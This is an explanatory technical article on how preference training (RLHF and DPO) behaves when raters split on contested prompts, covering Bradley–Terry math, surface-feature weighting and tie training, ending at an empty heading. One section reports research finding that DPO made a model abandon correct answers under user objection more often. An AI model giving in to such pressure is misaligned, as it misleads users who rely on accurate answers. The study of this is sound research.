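# What preference training optimizes when raters disagree: length, style, hedging and the reference model

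## How rater disagreement removes the reward for taking a side

Preference training is the stage of making a chatbot that follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue text from the web. People compare pairs of answers the model has written, and developers adjust it to write more answers like the ones people preferred. This stage has a lot to do with how chatbots sound. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

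RLHF works best where people broadly agree about which answer is better. On a question such as whether the death penalty is just, one rater picks the answer that defends it, another picks the answer that condemns it, and both choices enter the dataset with equal weight. A contested prompt is one like this, where raters hold opposed values and their preferences between the positions roughly cancel. When those preferences cancel, something other than the position determines what the trained model's answer looks like.

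### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe for preference training. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model learns to answer questions by imitating good examples. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods were carried over to ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Current recipes use many more rounds of training, and in many popular datasets another language model, rather than a person, chooses the better answer.

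The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between A's score and B's score into the probability that A beats B. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Conversely, if A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the corresponding gap is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

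Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. Suppose half the raters choose A and half choose B, and let d be the gap r_A − r_B. The average loss on that pair is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), and its slope, σ(d) − ½, is zero only at d = 0. Any gap in favour of A raises the loss for the raters who chose B by more than it lowers the loss for the others. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they are also evenly split, because their comparisons only hold the gap more firmly at zero.

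The last step works on the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over possible answers y to a prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

(expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it to be the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models match, and it grows as they part. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. A larger β means a stronger tie to the reference model. (Some papers put the coefficient the other way up. In Halpern, Micha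 and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a larger β means a weaker tie.)

This objective has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one:

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

To see why, rewrite the objective as −β · KL(π ‖ π∗) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π∗. For two answers the constant drops out:

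π∗(A)/π∗(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Put a gap of zero into this. The exponential becomes 1, whatever the value of β, and the trained model keeps the odds with which it started. If the reference model defended the death penalty in 30% of its answers and condemned it in 70%, and all those answers score the same, the optimal policy still splits 30 to 70. A zero gap leaves an existing lean exactly where it was, which is not the same as pushing the model toward neutrality. (All this describes the ideal optimum. A real network can't set the probability of every answer separately.)

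Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the closed form for the optimal policy to write the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Developers put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, toward that same optimum, without a separate reward model.

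### What goes into a choice

It helps to take a single rater's choice apart. When rater i compares A with B, the difference that the rater perceives is

substance_i + surface_i + noise.

The substantive margin comes from what the answers say. The surface part comes from their form, such as length, headings, lists or stock phrases, which a writer could change without changing the content. Noise is everything that would differ if the same person compared the same answers again. The Bradley–Terry model already includes noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the probability of choosing A is exactly σ(substance_i + surface_i).

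Style and content are harder to separate in real answers. Lambert compares a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a long one that has headings and bullet points but also contains more advice. A rater may pick the long one for its advice or its formatting, and the label is the same either way.

Rewarding a surface feature can be right, because some people do find a longer answer more useful. A feature is spurious if it predicts raters' choices in the training data but does not make an answer better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) isolates such features with synthetic data. Each answer has a hidden quality, a set of core features and a set of spurious ones, and the labels depend only on the quality. Because the spurious features correlate with quality, a reward model can still learn them as a shortcut. To prevent this, the paper proposes taking a winning answer, keeping its core features,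 replacing its spurious features with those of a randomly drawn answer, and training the reward model to treat the two versions as tied.

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. On most prompts raters also reward answers for being right, but when they disagree about which answer is right, style and those subtle preferences could be nearly all that training rewards.

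### How a split comes out even

Raters may split 50–50 because they hold opposing convictions. They may also split because they don't care which position the answer takes but the form makes them choose one, or because they are tired or confused by the instructions and answer at random. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word noise for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or plain error, and treats disagreement that comes from personal beliefs as signal worth keeping. The reward model can't distinguish between the two because its training data shows only which answer won and which lost.

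Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the average direction of preference, regardless of the fitting method. When choices split 50–50, a lasting division among raters, universal indifference and pure noise all produce the same labels, so no test on those labels can tell them apart.

Showing the same rater the same pair twice can help distinguish persistent disagreement from random choice. If raters form two equal camps with firm preferences, two different raters disagree half the time, but each rater gives the same answer both times. If raters choose at random, one person's two answers differ as often as two people's answers do. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two disagreement rates is exactly half of the persistent part, which they define as the variance between raters in average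 preference. Adding a "no preference" option then separates indifference from noise. Their evidence consists of mathematical proof and simulated data, so developers can use it to decide what to collect, but not to predict what they would find.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few public preference datasets keep the labels of individual raters. MultiPref does, with 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts on a five-point scale. The two experts disagree on 50.1% of the pairs. That figure probably includes pairs where one expert saw a tie and the other a winner, so the share where they chose opposite winners is probably lower. Still, that is a lot of disagreement between raters selected for their expertise.

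Some rater disagreement has to be noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, brought ten participants back after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical annotator routinely gives closely similar prompts and answers scores at least 15 points apart. These figures cover comparisons of all sorts, and people may well be more consistent on the death penalty, since most already know what they think about it.

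Two answers can also look evenly matched when the difference between them is large but hard to see. For example, a rater who skims two essays on rent control may find them about equal even though one misreports the evidence. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default plus the rater's attention times the true difference. The default includes easily noticed cues such as format. As attention falls to zero, the true difference drops out and the default stays, so the rater's choices still depend on features like bullet points but not on content. More labels can make up for inattention, but if attention halves, finding out which answer is better takes about four times as many.

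### Two camps and a longer answer

In a small example, half the raters value a stance at +2 relative to its opposite and the other half value it at −2, so their preferences cancel. All the raters share a preference for one surface feature, length, and value a longer answer at +0.5 relative to a shorter one.

When two answers have equal length and take opposite sides, the first camp prefers its own side with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and the second camp prefers the first camp's side with probability 0.12, so the average is exactly one half. The learned stance gap is therefore 0, even though every rater has a strong preference.

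Now let the longer answer take one side and the shorter answer the other. The camp that agrees with the longer answer sees a gap of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The other camp sees −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The longer answer wins with probability

(σ(2.5) + σ(−1.5))/2 ≈ (0.924 + 0.182)/2 ≈ 0.553,

and the matching score gap is ln(0.553/0.447) ≈ 0.21. Both camps like length by 0.5, and the data show less than half of that.

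The rest is lost because σ flattens away from 50%. If a rater already prefers an answer with 88% probability, the extra length raises that only to 92%. For a rater in the opposing camp, it raises 12% to 18%. On average, length adds about five percentage points, compared with twelve for a rater with no view on the question. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which is that the choice rate of a mixed population is the average of σ over the types of rater, not σ of the average. Medical statisticians call this effect noncollapsibility. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, but multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 after averaging over a strong background variable.

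The surface signal shrinks as the camps' convictions get stronger. The learned length gap between opposite stances is 0.40 with camps at ±1, 0.09 at ±3 and 0.04 at ±4, and it never quite reaches zero.

The reward for length does not shrink when both answers take the same side. The stance then cancels out of each rater's comparison, so both camps score the longer answer 0.5 higher, and it wins 62% of the time. Length is therefore worth 0.5 in same-side pairs and 0.21 in opposite-side pairs, while the stance is worth nothing in either.

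No single set of scores can reproduce both numbers. Xing shows that such scores exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the log-odds are 0.5 from a long answer in favour to a short answer in favour, 0 from there to a short answer against, and −0.21 back to the long answer in favour. They add up to 0.29, so the reward model can only fit the comparisons approximately. If all pairings of the four possible answers are equally common, the best fit scores length at about 0.36 and stance at 0. If the two answers in most pairs share a stance, as they will when the model that wrote them already mostly takes one side, the length score moves up toward 0.5. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) classes a rater's camp as "hidden context", meaning something that affects the label but isn't an input to the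 reward model, and proves that the resulting compromise ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

Shirali and colleagues argue that the natural target for a mixed population is the average of its members' rewards, which here is 0 for stance and 0.5 for length. By that standard, 0.36 for length is too low, because disagreement makes the reward model give too little weight to a taste that everybody shares. They also prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, though even pairs of labels known to come from the same person allow a partial correction.

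Camps are seldom exactly equal, but the learned gap between their stances shrinks as the split approaches even. With convictions still at ±2, the gap in the majority's favor is 0.31 at a 60–40 split and 0.15 at 55–45. Over a fairly wide range of splits, a modest preference for length is enough for a long answer on the minority side to win most comparisons with a short one on the majority side, as long as the minority makes up more than about 43% of the raters.

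The example's weakest assumption is that everyone prefers longer answers. If people like a long defence of their own view but resent a long defence of the other, their preferences about length split along the same line as their preferences about stance. Both then cancel out, because the reward reflects only preferences that the two sides share.

The example also distinguishes the ways an even split can arise, if the dataset records which pairs share a stance. The last column of the table covers two answers of equal length on opposite sides.

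| Why the stances tie | Length gap, same stance | Length gap, opposite stances | Same rater reverses when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed camps at ±2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 21% |
| Nobody minds the stance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Raters who are indifferent to stance leave the surface signal intact, raters who answer at random remove it, and opposed camps weaken it in some pairs but not in others. Real data will mix all three. If half the raters flip coins and the rest care only about length, the length gap is about 0.25 whether or not the two responses take opposite stances. Someone who looked only at pairs with opposite stances could easily mistake that for the two-camp figure of 0.21.

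### What could fill the gap

Cancellation alone does not produce a both-sides answer, one that sets out the opposing positions and endorses none. Suppose two equally large camps each value their own side at +1, the other side at −1 and a both-sides answer at 0. The both-sides answer beats each one-sided answer half the time, so all three get the same score, and the closed-form solution leaves their probabilities where the reference model had them. If trained models do favour balance on contested prompts, something other than cancellation must be the cause.

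Surface features may explain why preference-trained models give balanced answers. A both-sides answer tends to run long and suits headings and lists, and if raters in both camps like those things, the reward model may be rewarding the form rather than the balance. Alternatively, people on both sides may like a fair hearing of the question, in which case the reward is for substance they both value. Or the reference model may already have given balanced answers and preference training merely preserved them, perhaps with some help from typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer text to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability. The balance may also come from developers' rules rather than raters' votes, since developers write rules on how their models should handle political questions and train the models to follow them.

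## How surface features gain weight when the substantive signal cancels

In the example of the two camps, an answer received some reward for its length but none for its stance. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out more generally how much weight preference training puts on a feature like length, and what could remove that weight. They analyze DPO, but the same equations describe the reward model in RLHF if β is 1 and the starting weights are zero.

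### A policy that adds up features

Each answer has a list of numbers φ(x, y), one per feature, such as accuracy, length or number of headings. The policy is log-linear, meaning the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). The vector θ holds one weight per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The paper divides the features into causal ones, which determine how good an answer is, and spurious ones, which do not.

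For one comparison, let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ̃ be the change in the weights since the reference model. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(β θ̃·Δφ),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with β θ̃·Δφ as the reward gap. The outcome depends on two averages over the dataset. The first, μ, is the average of Δφ, so it records how much more of each feature the winners have than the losers. The second, Σ, is a table of average products. Its diagonal records how much the two answers in a pair typically differ in each feature, and its other entries record which differences tend to occur together.

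Before training, θ̃ is zero, so the model gives every winner a probability of one half, and the gradient of the average loss is −(β/2)μ. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so if winners are longer than losers on average, the first step raises the weight on length, regardless of why they are longer.

As the weights grow, pairs that the model already ranks correctly push less. For small reward gaps the gradient becomes

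−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ̃,

and training settles where this is zero:

Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ.

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this equation, so more data of the same kind will make the estimates of μ and Σ more precise but won't change where training converges.

The equation approximates σ(z) as ½ + z/4. The error is less than 0.02 for reward gaps up to 1, but reaches 0.12 at a gap of 2. If a single feature decides the comparisons and wins 60% of them, the approximation gives a reward gap of 0.40, compared with an exact value of 0.405. At 90%, it gives 1.6 instead of 2.2. The approximation therefore works well for contested prompts, where gaps are small, but understates the weights where raters mostly agree.

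### Mean bias, leakage and how they can cancel

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ̃_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_sc μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_sc²).

Moya and colleagues call the part with μ_s mean bias, meaning that winners have more of the feature than losers. They call the part with Σ_sc μ_c correlation leakage, because it comes from the spurious feature's correlation with the causal one. They prove that if either μ_s or Σ_sc is nonzero, the spurious weight is too, unless the two parts cancel exactly. They set this exception aside because it would almost never occur in a randomly drawn problem.

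Suppose the better answer wins 80% of comparisons and is also the longer one in 75% of pairs, and raters don't care about length. If each difference counts as +1 or −1, then μ_c = 0.6 and Σ_sc = 0.5. The longer answer wins 65% of the time, so μ_s = 0.3. The numerator is therefore 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.

The same thing happens whenever raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to features that the policy can represent. If their log-odds are w·Δφ and the gaps are small, then μ is about ½Σw, and the equation gives θ̃ = w/β. Training recovers the raters' weights, including a weight of zero on length.

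The first gradient step still raises the weight on length, and later steps have to reverse the increase. In one of the paper's simulations with raters of this sort, the total weight on spurious features overshoots and then drifts down, but after 15,000 steps it is still above the predicted value. A model that stops training early could keep some of that excess. Otherwise, a lasting weight on surface features needs another cause, and the obvious one is that raters do respond to form.

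### What is left when the stances cancel

On a contested prompt, let the causal feature be the answer's stance. Each side wins as often as it loses, so μ_c = 0 and the leakage term disappears. If the surface feature is equally common on both sides, Σ_sc is zero as well, which leaves

θ̃_s = (2/β) · μ_s/Σ_ss,

with no weight on stance.

Suppose that in every pair one answer has headings and the other doesn't, and the one with headings wins 60% of the time. Then μ_s = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and Σ_ss = 1, so the learned weight is 0.4/β. The reward gap is 0.4, which multiplies the policy's odds of writing the answer with headings by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.1, a value that Moya and colleagues use to train a language model, that factor is about 55. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the optimal policy would write the one with headings 98% of the time. A real training run may stop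 well short of this optimum, and some algorithms rescale reward gaps before using them. Still, when no other reward offsets it, a slight preference among raters can make a feature appear in nearly all of the model's answers.

The stance drops out completely only if form and stance are unrelated. Suppose the answers on one side have the headings in 75% of pairs, but that side still wins only half its comparisons. Headings win 60%, as before. The solution then puts about 0.53/β on headings and −0.27/β on that side's stance. The stance weight is negative because a side that needs better formatting to break even must be the less popular one. Equal win counts in the raw data therefore don't guarantee that the reward is neutral between the positions.

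Moya and colleagues assume that raters' preferences don't change when a spurious feature changes and the causal features stay fixed. The headings example violates that assumption. If the stances cancel and headings don't correlate with any other merit, responses with headings can win 60% of comparisons only because raters like headings. Headings are therefore not spurious by this definition, though the arithmetic still holds because it uses only averages of the data.

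### Weight carried over from ordinary prompts

Contested prompts are probably a small part of most preference datasets. A log-linear policy has a single weight for length, so whatever it learns about length from prompts about recipes and coding also applies to prompts about the death penalty.

Ordinary prompts can leave a lasting weight on length even if no rater cares about it, because a model can't perfectly identify the better answer. In the earlier case, the better answer wins 80% of comparisons and is longer in 75% of pairs. If the model's estimate of which answer is better is right in 90% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length, then length is a second clue to quality, and the model lowers its loss by using it. The exact best fit puts a weight of 0.94/β on the model's estimate of quality and 0.32/β on length.

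On an ordinary prompt this does little harm. A short answer that looks better still beats a long one that looks worse, by a reward gap of 0.62. On a contested prompt where both answers look equally good and stance adds no reward, length alone puts the longer answer ahead by 0.32.

How to fix the weight on a surface feature depends on whether it comes from contested prompts or ordinary ones. If raters on contested prompts lean toward longer answers, better instructions for those raters could help. If the weight comes from ordinary prompts, the model would favor longer answers even if raters on contested prompts were indifferent to length. A developer could check by training once with the contested prompts and once without them. If the preference for long political answers remains without those prompts, it must come from elsewhere.

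Moya and colleagues used a small neural network and synthetic comparisons to test whether surface features keep their weight as training data grows. Each option had a hidden quality, which the content features recorded with a lot of noise and a shortcut feature tracked almost exactly. A fixed random network mixed all the features, so the model never received them separately. When the test reversed the shortcut's relation to quality, accuracy stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This is expected when the shortcut measures quality better than the content features do. The setup is an extreme case of a model that detects quality imperfectly.

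A linear experiment in the same paper is harder to explain. Its simulated raters respond only to causal features, yet accuracy under reversed correlations levels off just below chance as the data grow from 200 to 50,000 pairs. Under the cancellation argument, a linear model with that much data should have dropped the spurious features. Something else in the setup must be keeping them in use, perhaps the limit on the size of the weights.

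The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. After DPO training on 5,000 pairs, the model chose between two hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, location, star rating and amenities. Its street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees did not affect its value but had a 0.99 correlation with it in training. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. So the model learned to use features that determined value, such as price and location, but it also relied heavily on irrelevant ones, such as lobby size.

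Each of these tasks has only one kind of prompt, so none shows that a weight learned on one topic transfers to another. A large model could learn that length matters for recipes but not for politics, which a linear model with one weight per feature can't do. Whether it does depends on how many contested comparisons are in its training data and how strongly training favors treating the two kinds of prompt differently.

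### A habit learned from comparisons that never display it

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that preference training can carry habits into situations its data barely cover. Sycophantic agreement is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers measured it in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. They took 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly and objected to each answer in 11 ways. The model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

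Almost none of the comparisons resemble this situation. Only 4% involve more than one turn of conversation, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 comparisons. A language-model judge classified 5.9% of winning answers and 6.4% of losing ones as endorsing the user's stance. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer won only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the data would expect it to make the model slightly less sycophantic.

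The increase came mostly from which model wrote each answer. In about half the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every winning answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every losing one. The reward that best fits such labels is the log of the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. DPO therefore moves the student toward whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, and the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic. The student gave in 35% of the time when trained on these labels, but only 0.6% of the time when Blank and colleagues swapped the winners and losers.

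They then trained 15 students on answers from other pairs of models. The log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other training methods that contrast a winner with a loser raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that looked most responsible for the increase didn't help, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

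By the same logic, a student could learn to give both sides on political questions from comparisons with no political content, if the winning model did so more than the losing model. Blank and colleagues didn't test this; they looked only at factual questions under pressure and students with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect also depends on winners and losers coming from models with different habits. On the half of the data where GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models, training produced less than half of the full increase in sycophancy. In Tülu 3, another open model, all the comparisons come from that kind of judging, and sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. If one model writes both answers in every pair, as in the classic recipe for RLHF, the student has no difference between teachers to learn from.

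### Contested comparisons can also remove surface weight

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training. Developers add pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features, and choose the winner of each pair by a coin flip. The loss function stays the same.

Even random labels can change how much weight a model gives to length. Suppose two answers are tied, each is equally likely to be labeled better, and the model scores the longer one higher by 1. When the label favors the longer answer, the upward push on the length weight has a strength of only σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, because the model already gave that label a fairly high probability. When the label favors the shorter answer, the downward push has a strength of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. On average, the weight falls until the model scores the two answers equally. The causal features are the same in both answers, so these pairs put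 no direct pressure on the causal weights.

In the headings example, let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and T the average squared difference in headings between tied answers. The weight becomes

(2/β) · αμ_s/(αΣ_ss + (1 − α)T).

If there are as many ties as ordinary pairs, and the tied answers have the same ±1 difference in headings, then α = ½ and T = 1. The weight falls from 0.4/β to 0.2/β because the answer with more headings now wins 55% of all comparisons. If the tied answers differ by twice as much, T is 4 and the weight falls to 0.08/β.

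Contested prompts can produce this kind of data. If raters split evenly over two essays on the death penalty, and their choices don't depend on form, the labels look like coin flips. The loss is the same whether the raters are passionate or indifferent. A model trained on many such comparisons would put less weight on length and headings, so disagreement alone doesn't make a model favor surface features.

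The weight a surface feature gains depends on how strongly raters who split on substance still favor one form. Suppose 80% of comparisons are ordinary, with responses that use headings winning 60% of those, and the other 20% are contested. Suppose also that headings aren't correlated with quality or stance.

| Headings win this share of contested pairs | Learned weight on headings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32/β |
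| 55% | 0.36/β |
| 60% | 0.40/β |
| 65% | 0.44/β |

Contested pairs raise the weight on headings only if raters lean toward headings more on those prompts than on others. Strong convictions make that less likely because they weaken the signal for form, as in the two-camp example. Pairs judged by raters with such convictions would usually dilute a weight learned from other pairs, while raters who find two essays about equally good and pick the tidier one would raise it. In either case, whatever weight remains affects contested answers most, because other features do the least to separate them.

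If one of the two essays misreports the evidence and raters still divide by stance, the balanced labels also train the model to give accuracy little weight. Moya and colleagues simulated near ties, in which the answers also differ slightly in their causal features, and found little harm when the variance was 0.1 in the causal features and 5 in the spurious ones. Two essays by partisans may well differ more in quality than that.

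### How well tie training works

In the linear experiments, the spurious weights shrank about as much as the formula predicts. When spurious features vary five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, the formula predicts that a mixture with 30% ties will cut the weights to about a third, and 50% ties to a sixth. In the neural network, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under the reversed shortcut from about 25% to about 70%.

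Moya and colleagues took ties, pairs of hotels with nearly equal value, and gave one hotel in each pair, chosen at random, the best spurious attributes and the other the worst. They compared these with ties whose spurious attributes still followed the small difference in value. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
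|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that follow value | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties of strong random contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both tie-trained models had the same amount of extra data, so quantity can't explain the gap of nearly ten points between them in the last column. In a separate run, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations by 11.4 points, about half the gain when they made up 50%.

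These are clean results on an artificial problem. The model is tiny by current standards, the correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than anything likely in human comparisons, and lobby size is easier to vary on its own than the style of an essay. Moya and colleagues leave tests on natural preference data to future work.

The follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, examines which ties are worth including. If the model scores one tied answer higher than the other by m, the average update from that tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), so it is zero when the scores are equal. A few ties increase the model's reliance on spurious features, because reducing one spurious weight can raise another when the features overlap. Of the rules that work well, picking the ties with the largest score gaps takes the least compute, since it only requires running the model on each candidate.

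With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on the hotel task under reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the model chose between a safe and an unsafe reply. The safe reply usually contained more copies of a certain emoji in training but fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe reply with the same reply stripped of its emojis. Selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy, and random ties gave 59.3%.

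Contested comparisons reduce the weights on length and layout only if they pair a long, neatly formatted essay with a short, plain one and raters split evenly between the two. Pairs with the same length and layout do not reduce those weights, however evenly raters split.

### Letting raters say that neither answer is better

Most preference datasets force a choice, so real ties enter them as wins and losses. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply a version of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. It adds a number k, at least 1, that sets how readily raters call a tie:

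P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A)/(exp(r_A) + k·exp(r_B)).

The probability that B wins has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. At k = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to the ordinary one. At k = 3, raters call a tie half the time when two answers have equal rewards.

Liu and colleagues assume that raters who see a tie but have to choose will pick at random. They prove that an ordinary reward model trained on such choices understates every real difference. With k = 3 and a true gap of 1, A wins 48% of comparisons, B wins 11% and 42% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly raises A's share to 68%, from which the reward model learns a gap of 0.77.

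The effect of forced choices on surface features depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption. If raters choose at random when they have no preference, their forced choices work as tie training, and a developer who collects "no preference" votes and then discards those pairs loses some of the protection this training provides. But if raters settle ties by picking the longer answer, the forced choices add weight to surface features, and a "no preference" button would prevent this. Liu and colleagues couldn't check how raters settle ties because human comparisons with a tie option were too scarce, so they had language models label the ties instead.

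## What trained reward models score on divisive comparisons

If raters split evenly over two answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both answers get the same score. A reward model could reach that minimum if it could set the gap for each pair separately, but a real one has to predict from the text how people will vote, including on answers outside its training data. Several groups have measured how well reward models do this, mostly on ordinary questions such as requests for recipes or gift advice. None of them scored opposed essays on something like the death penalty, so their evidence about contested prompts is indirect.

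### Pairs that divide raters

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had offered only combined labels, and released those votes with the help of the datasets' creators. The datasets were MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, which has about 12,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five crowdworkers score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers counts as that rater's preference.

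A pair is divisive if raters disagree about which answer is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, more than a slight preference means a difference of two points or more. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are divisive.

A pair that splits raters three to one also counts as divisive, so some divisive pairs may have a clear favorite. If 80% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, four randomly chosen raters would still disagree on 59% of the pairs, though not all of those would include a strong preference. A reward model that gives the favorite an 80% chance in such a pair is correct.

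### The gap on agreed, tied and divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models for each dataset from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested them on about 500 new pairs per dataset. The table shows the average probability that a reward model gives to whichever answer it scores higher, so 0.5 would mean it scores both answers the same. "Majority" means each training pair had one label, the majority's choice. "All votes" means every rater's vote was a separate training example.

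| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divisive | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly divisive | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models are about as decisive on divisive pairs as on agreed ones. The difference between 0.798 and 0.786 means little with 178 and 127 pairs. On HelpSteer2, divisive pairs fall between ties and agreed preferences, and with majority labels they are closer to the agreed ones. Gaps are larger in every column for strongly divisive pairs, in which raters have significant preferences in both directions, than for divisive pairs as a whole.

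These numbers overstate how lopsided the rewards are. The measure is always calculated for the higher-scoring answer, so it can't fall below 0.5, and any random error in the scores pushes it up. If the true gap were zero in every pair and the error in the gap had a standard deviation of 1, the average would be about 0.67. The agreed ties average roughly that with majority labels, so noise alone could explain their result.

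Noise of the same size on both kinds of pair can't explain why divisive pairs get larger score gaps than ties. But the errors could be larger on divisive pairs, and the averages don't show how often the higher score goes to the answer most raters chose. Whether the gap reflects the raters' preferences or an error hardly matters for the policy, because training pushes it toward the higher-scoring answer either way.

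Larger public reward models have the same problem. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong model, averages 0.84 on comparisons where raters agreed on a preference and 0.76 where they agreed on a tie. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward separates the two groups better, with an average score gap of 7.33 for agreed preferences and 3.48 for agreed ties, but the gap for ties is still large.

A plausible reason is that the gap in scores grows with how different two answers are. When a reward is a weighted sum of features, answers that differ a lot in length, layout and approach will tend to get scores that are far apart, and they also give raters more to disagree about. Similar answers get close scores, and raters call them a tie. The gap would then depend more on how much the answers differ than on how well raters agree about them.

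Language models that judge answers also pick winners where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge a widely used evaluation prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of divisive pairs, 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on a preference, and 42.6% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%, respectively.

The judge also favored one style of refusal when both responses in a divisive MultiPref pair refused a potentially harmful request. When only one refusal encouraged the user to seek professional help, it won 77% of comparisons and lost 12%. A refusal that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%. A reward model trained on this judge's labels would learn a clear preference for one style of refusal from pairs on which people disagreed.

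### How a majority vote turns a narrow lead into a firm one

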